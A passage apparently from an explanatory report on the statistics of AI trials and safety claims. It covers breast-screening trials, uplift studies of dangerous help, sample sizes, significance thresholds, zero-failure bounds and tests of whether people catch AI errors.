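England launched a much larger randomised trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It will cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial is planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, each using one randomly allocated AI product, according to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). One group will have standard reading, another will have AI as the second reader, and in the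 third, AI will decide how many people read each mammogram, much as in MASAI. Each group will be about four times as large as MASAI's, which should make the confidence interval for interval cancers roughly half as wide. Enrolment is due to end in November 2028, and that analysis requires more than three years of follow-up afterwards, so its results can't come before late 2031.

### When the product changes before the results arrive

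MASAI took almost five years from the first woman's enrolment to the final results. By then, a newer version of the AI, Transpara 2.1, had been available to clinics for about a year. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 old Norwegian mammograms with known outcomes. With the newer version, the share of screen-detected cancers given the highest score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%, because 23 of the 200 moved up to the highest score and 24 dropped below it. The newer version also gave the highest score to more of the women who had originally had false alarms.

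This kind of comparison is quick and can catch an update that is clearly worse, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. It also works only because a mammogram stays the same whichever version analyzes it. A new chatbot model would give different replies, which would lead users to ask different questions, so researchers can't simply replay old conversations.

Even an unchanged system may behave differently in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, where it ran without affecting care. The incoming data differed from the earlier data, and the researchers had to recalibrate the AI's threshold.

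A trial like MASAI is therefore feasible for a narrow product that changes little over several years, but not for every version of a general model that its developer replaces every few months. A hospital or developer could keep assigning cases at random as versions change, checking quick outcomes such as false alarms for each version and counting rarer harms across all of them. EDITH's plans include methods for monitoring AI after national adoption. But combining results across versions makes sense only if the versions are similar, and a new general model may have new abilities and fail in new ways.

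A trial of a popular chatbot could enrol 100,000 users very quickly. Finding out what had happened to them two years later would be much harder, because most uses of a chatbot have no equivalent of Sweden's cancer registry.

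## What evidence would support a safety claim

The Swedish screening trial could support a safety claim because its researchers chose a narrow claim in advance and recruited enough women to test it. Claims about AI are often vaguer. A single safety report may contain the claims that AI helps people on average, that the human catches the AI's errors, and that the model gives novices no dangerous help, but each claim needs its own participants, outcome and test.

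### Matching the design to the claim

| Claim | Design | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps people on average | Randomly assign typical users to work with AI or with their usual tools | The whole confidence interval is above the smallest gain worth having | The whole interval is below that gain |
| People catch the AI's errors | Give typical users cases that the AI gets wrong, and randomly assign some of them to work without it | The upper limit for the share of errors people miss is below a preset maximum | The lower limit is above that maximum |
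| The model gives novices no dangerous help | Randomly assign motivated novices to the internet alone, or to the internet plus the model without its safeguards | The upper limit for the model's benefit is below a preset margin on every route to harm | The lower limit is above the margin on any route |

Any other result is inconclusive, as the results of small studies usually are. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 exercise in which 15 teams worked either with or without a language model and showed no significant uplift (p = .64). Even with the most even split possible, the exercise could have reliably detected only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, so it neither supports nor refutes the third claim.

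Evidence that a team performs well overall doesn't show that the person will catch the AI's errors. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), AI generally helped people find defects in video games. But when the AI misjudged a case, people using it were right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for people working without it. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) warns that many military systems depend on a person to fix the machine's errors, and that testers generally don't check whether people do. Testers also tend to overlook cases where a person overrules a machine that was right.

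The third claim is the hardest to support, partly because it requires a large sample. In the biology laboratory trial, 6.6% of novices finished the core tasks without AI. If AI made no difference to that rate, a trial would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that AI adds no more than 5 percentage points, and about 2,400 per group for a margin of 2 points. The claim also covers every route to harm. One clear case of dangerous help is enough to refute it, but a trial can test only a few routes, so a reassuring result doesn't rule out harm through the others.

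A small study may still support a more modest claim. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a study too small for significant results, but identifies several points where controls might limit misuse without blocking legitimate work.

### What researchers who run these studies say

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies of language models. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology, and all but one were randomised trials. Three of the studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings provide little evidence about how developers run their own trials.

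The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. By the rule of thumb from the first section, a study with two groups of 55 can reliably detect an effect of √(16/55), or about 0.54 standard deviations. The average gain over unaided people in the 2026 meta-analysis was almost the same (0.53), and small studies have probably inflated that average. If the outcome is success or failure and half of the control group succeeds, AI would have to raise the success rate to about 76% for the study to reliably detect the effect. If only 6.6% succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial, AI would have to roughly quadruple the rate, to about 26%.

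A median-sized study is therefore big enough to find large average benefits, but it can miss a doubling of a rare and dangerous ability. It is also too small to show who benefits. To find out whether people skilled with AI gain more than beginners, researchers have to compare the two groups' gains, each estimated from half of the participants. With 110 people, those gains would have to differ by about 1.1 standard deviations for the study to detect the difference reliably.

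The interviewees also described problems that a larger sample wouldn't solve, such as the model changing during a study. A cybersecurity researcher noticed that what was nominally the same model had begun refusing more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues point out that if an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups stays fair, but the result applies to a changing product. If participants have different versions at the same time, it is unclear what the study has tested. The proposed remedy is for developers to guarantee a fixed version until the study ends, which depends on their cooperation. The laboratory trial deliberately gave participants new models as they came out. That suits a study of what current AI can do for people, but the result can't be attributed to any single model.

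People in the control group may also use AI anyway. An interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, in which patients usually can't get the drug themselves. If 20% of a control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group does, the measured difference will be 80% of the true one, and the study will need about 56% more people to detect it. In a study of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, this error makes the model look safer than it is. Researchers can block AI websites, issue locked-down laptops or keep the groups apart. They can also offer an amnesty at the end, so that participants can admit to using AI without losing their payment. These measures don't help when people refuse to work without AI, as happened in METR's second programming experiment.

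Participants also differ in how well they use AI. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for somebody who had never used it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand, train everybody to a minimum level, and balance the groups by skill. A harder problem is that safety decisions often concern the next few years, when people will probably be better at using AI than participants are now. To estimate how much this matters, researchers could give some participants weeks of practice with the model before the test. If those people gained much more from the model than the others, a result from beginners would be too reassuring.

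Finally, developers withhold details. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something. Paskov and colleagues suggest tiered access, in which the public gets enough information to interpret the result and approved reviewers see the sensitive parts. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) goes further, recommending that government AI institutes, such as those in the United States and Britain, register study plans securely and review them before data collection.

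Companies often release a product in stages, and one proposal is to choose at random who gets it first and compare those people with the ones still waiting. This could produce much larger studies. They would suit claims about average benefit and, if researchers can later establish the right answers, claims about catching errors. They wouldn't suit claims about dangerous help, because the release would begin before anyone knew the result.

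Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single uplift study can settle whether a system is safe, and that decisions should rest on several studies with different designs. Different designs matter because five small trials whose control groups all have easy access to chatbots would tend to have the same error, so their agreement would be weak evidence that their result is correct.

### How strict should the test be?

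Kelly and colleagues propose 33 guidelines for AI trials under five principles. Four of the principles are the types of validity from the first section, and the fifth covers transparency and whether others can check and repeat the work. Under the guidelines, researchers should name one main outcome in advance, give both groups the same interface apart from the AI, and keep graders from knowing which participants used it. They should also record how much participants used the AI and report harms such as lost skills.

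Kelly and colleagues' most demanding guideline is that new claims that AI causes an effect should reach p < .005 instead of the usual .05, with looser standards for direct replications and very large preregistered studies. To see why this might help, suppose one in five of the effects researchers look for is real, and every study has 80% power. Out of 100 studies, 16 will detect a real effect. At the 5% level, another four will report an effect that doesn't exist, so a fifth of the positive findings will be false. At the 0.5% level, the false share falls to about 2%.

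But a stricter significance threshold requires about 70% more people to keep the same power, according to the Center for Open Science's *We should redefine statistical significance*. Kelly and colleagues advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when nobody knows how large an effect to expect. Detecting an effect of that size at the stricter threshold with 80% power takes roughly 330 to 590 people in total, three to five times the median in the interviews.

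*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues for nearly the opposite priority, because missing a real effect is worse than raising a false alarm when the concern is whether an AI gives dangerous help. It therefore recommends keeping the 5% significance level, aiming for 95% power, and correcting leniently for multiple tests.

The two recommendations require almost the same sample size. Kelly's 0.5% threshold with 80% power needs about 26.6/d² people per group, and the alternative, a 5% threshold with 95% power, needs about 26/d². They differ in which results count as significant. With 300 people per group and a true effect of d = 0.3, the 0.5% test would miss the effect about one time in five, and the 5% test about one time in twenty.

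Both positions are reasonable if the strict standard applies to whoever claims that the AI is beneficial or safe. A company that says its product makes nurses more accurate should have strong evidence. But if a trial finds, at p = .02, that a model helps novices with a dangerous task, the developer shouldn't dismiss the finding as suggestive. In this case, the developer needs strong evidence to claim that the help is too small to matter. Under the stricter standard, researchers would check whether a 99.5% confidence interval stays below the margin. For the laboratory trial, this would raise the largest plausible benefit from about 7 percentage points to about 12.

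Kelly and colleagues also say that the strength of a claim should depend on how far outsiders can check it. They describe four levels:

1. Disclosure: the researchers report which open-science practices they followed, such as preregistration, and how.
2. Sharing: they make the data, code and materials available.
3. Verification: an independent party confirms that the materials are complete and the code produces the reported results.
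4. Repeatability: other researchers rerun the analysis, try different reasonable analyses, and repeat the study with new participants.

Outside checks catch mistakes. Kelly and colleagues cite research in which about a quarter of articles contained significant coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share data and code. They also cite evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals. Anyone repeating a study should therefore plan for at least four times as many participants as the original effect size implies.

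Each of the first three levels builds on the one before, which is a problem for research on weapons. A team may have good reason not to publish its tasks or grading rubric, and would then fall short of the second and third levels. But an independent reviewer with secure access could still rerun the analysis and confirm the group sizes. For such studies, private verification should carry more weight than the scheme gives it.

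Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may be too costly for small teams, that AI changes faster than trials can run, and that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. Some of the guidelines, though, take almost no money or time. Naming the main outcome in advance, reporting group sizes and explaining what a ± sign means would have resolved several of the doubts about earlier studies. Recruiting more participants takes money and time, and the model under test may go out of date in the meantime. When the goal is to estimate an average benefit, a quick estimate for the current model may be more useful than a precise one for its predecessor. But a quick, small study can't support a claim that a model gives no dangerous help, because its confidence interval will nearly always include a worrying effect.

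### Averages hide rare failures

In another invented example, nurses judge 1,000 patients and are right about 90% of them without AI. The AI is right about 980 patients, and with its help the nurses are right about 95% of those. It is wrong about the other 20, and on those the nurses' accuracy falls to 40%. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 93.9%, so a trial would correctly show that AI helps on average. Among the 20 patients, however, mistakes rise from 2 to 12, which makes the ward less safe if those patients are the ones in most danger.

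A safety claim about rare failures therefore needs a limit on how often they happen. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The exact numbers are 29 failure-free trials for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The rule is old and widely used in medicine. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

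Three hundred trials is the minimum, and a good system can still fail the test. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials is only 22%. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and bringing it back below 1% takes about 473 trials in total with no further failures. Researchers who expect an occasional failure should plan for the larger number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good would make the bound invalid.

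The trials also have to be independent. Suppose 30 people each handle ten cases without a mistake. If some people always miss a certain kind of error, those 300 cases provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the data can't rule out that about 10% of users have the problem. Estimates for subgroups also depend on the number of people in them. If 30 of 300 participants are over 65 and none of them makes a mistake, the upper limit on the failure rate for that age group is still about 10%.

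Finding no failures is also weak evidence of safety if nobody looked for them properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing harms in medicine, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The Swedish trial used cancer records and two years of follow-up, while most chatbot studies end when the participant logs off.

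Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a test with no failures can be weak evidence about very rare ones. Suppose a model produces harmful output either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and 520 test prompts produce none. That result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely helps distinguish them. Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. If the two possible rates were 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts without harmful output would shift the odds tenfold in favor of the lower rate.

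Harder tests can be more efficient than longer ones. In another of Kaur's examples, a procedure makes an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so a single test without a failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. The two rates need to be far apart, because a procedure that makes nearly every model fail can't distinguish the safe ones. The failure rate in a hard test doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, so a safety claim may need evidence from both.

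### How many AI errors did people see?

When a person checks an AI's work, a mistake causes harm only if the AI makes it and the person misses it:

rate of missed errors = P(AI is wrong) × P(person misses it, given that the AI is wrong)

If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and people miss 30% of its errors, 0.6% of all cases end in a missed error. Srivastava (2026) uses a similar formula in *R-BED*, with a third factor for the severity of the harm, and points out that harm can occur without any technical failure, for instance through misuse.

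Developers can easily measure the AI's error rate by testing it alone. The share of those errors that people miss is much harder to measure, because a good AI makes few errors for them to catch. At an error rate of 2%, 300 ordinary cases contain about six errors. Even if people catch all six, researchers can't rule out a miss rate as high as 39%. To show that people miss fewer than 10%, researchers would need at least 29 errors, all of them caught, which would take about 1,450 ordinary cases. It is more practical to select cases that the AI gets wrong.

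Researchers at Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing in 2020. People and an AI work together on cases of increasing difficulty, including some that the AI handles badly, and the researchers plot joint performance against difficulty. A gradual decline suggests that people can cope when the AI performs badly, while a sudden drop marks a point where the team fails. Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the method aims to anticipate how a system will respond to untested situations.

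Their largest experiment included 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each person reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Everyone saw vital signs and laboratory results, and depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, both, or neither. Good performance meant more concern for the patients who turned out to have an emergency and less for the others.

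AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI's most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. The percentages are changes in how well participants told emergencies from other cases, relative to their performance without AI. For example, if participants without AI rated emergencies 4 points higher than other cases on average, a 60% improvement would widen the gap to 6.4 points, a 100% loss would remove it, and a 120% loss would leave emergencies rated 0.8 points lower.

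An average would have concealed this. Suppose every prediction produced either a 60% gain or a 108% loss, the midpoints of the ranges for the best and worst predictions. The average effect would be positive as long as the AI was wrong less than about 36% of the time. If it was wrong 10% of the time, the average improvement would be 43%.

The AI's notes did not protect people from its bad predictions. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which overwhelmed any effect of the notes. A different display might have given a different result. Participants had also handled some of the cases easily without AI but got them wrong after a misleading prediction, so the difficulty of the cases alone does not explain the errors.

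The size of these effects is less certain than the number of participants suggests, because there were only ten cases and the most misleading predictions must come from a few of them. Recruiting more nurses would not show whether another ten cases would produce the same collapse. The study also included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to establish whether experience protects people, and none of the participants' decisions affected a real patient.

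The general finding is better supported, because other researchers have seen it in other tasks. The video-game testers did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, and so did the British screening readers on cancers that the AI had missed. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it. A trial of that size could have missed a modest benefit from the correct explanations.

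Choosing test cases so that the AI errs often may make people look better at catching its errors than they would be in ordinary work. People who see the AI fail every few cases may become suspicious and check more carefully, whereas they might miss a larger share of its errors when it is nearly always right. Researchers could test this by giving one group frequent errors and another group rare ones. Until they do, a good result from a test with many AI errors is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, but a bad result is a serious warning because people might do even worse in ordinary work.

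Joint Activity Testing is also slower and more expensive than testing an AI alone, as its developers admit, and most of their earlier tests had only 20 to 30 participants. Whatever the testing method, anyone who claims that human oversight makes an AI system safe should report how people performed on the cases where the AI was wrong, and how many such cases there were.

### A checklist

| Question to ask of a study | Error it prevents |
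|---|---|
| Did the researchers state the claim, and the result that would refute it, before collecting data? | Choosing a claim to fit the result |
| Does the baseline match the claim: unaided people for augmentation, the better of the human and the AI alone for synergy, internet access for dangerous help? | Reporting a gain over the wrong alternative |
| Do participants resemble the people in the claim, both in skill at the task and in skill with AI? | Assuming that experts or determined attackers will perform like beginners |
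| Did real people take part? | Trusting simulated users who are easier to help |
| Does the analysis allow for repeated games, ratings or answers from the same person, and for small numbers of agents or cases? | Overstating how precise the result is |
| Is the whole confidence interval on the right side of a preset limit? | Treating "no significant difference" as "no difference" |
| Did the researchers check who in the control group used AI, who dropped out and which tasks people held back? | Mistaking a distorted comparison for a small effect |
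| Do the results show separately how people did when the AI was wrong? | Letting a good average hide dangerous failures |
| If there were no failures, is 3/n below the acceptable rate, counting only independent trials? | Treating a short clean record as proof of safety |
| Is the tested model, with the same tools and safeguards, the one that people will use? | Applying an old result to a new system |
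| Has anyone outside the team checked the analysis or repeated the study with new people? | Relying on a coding error or an unusual sample |
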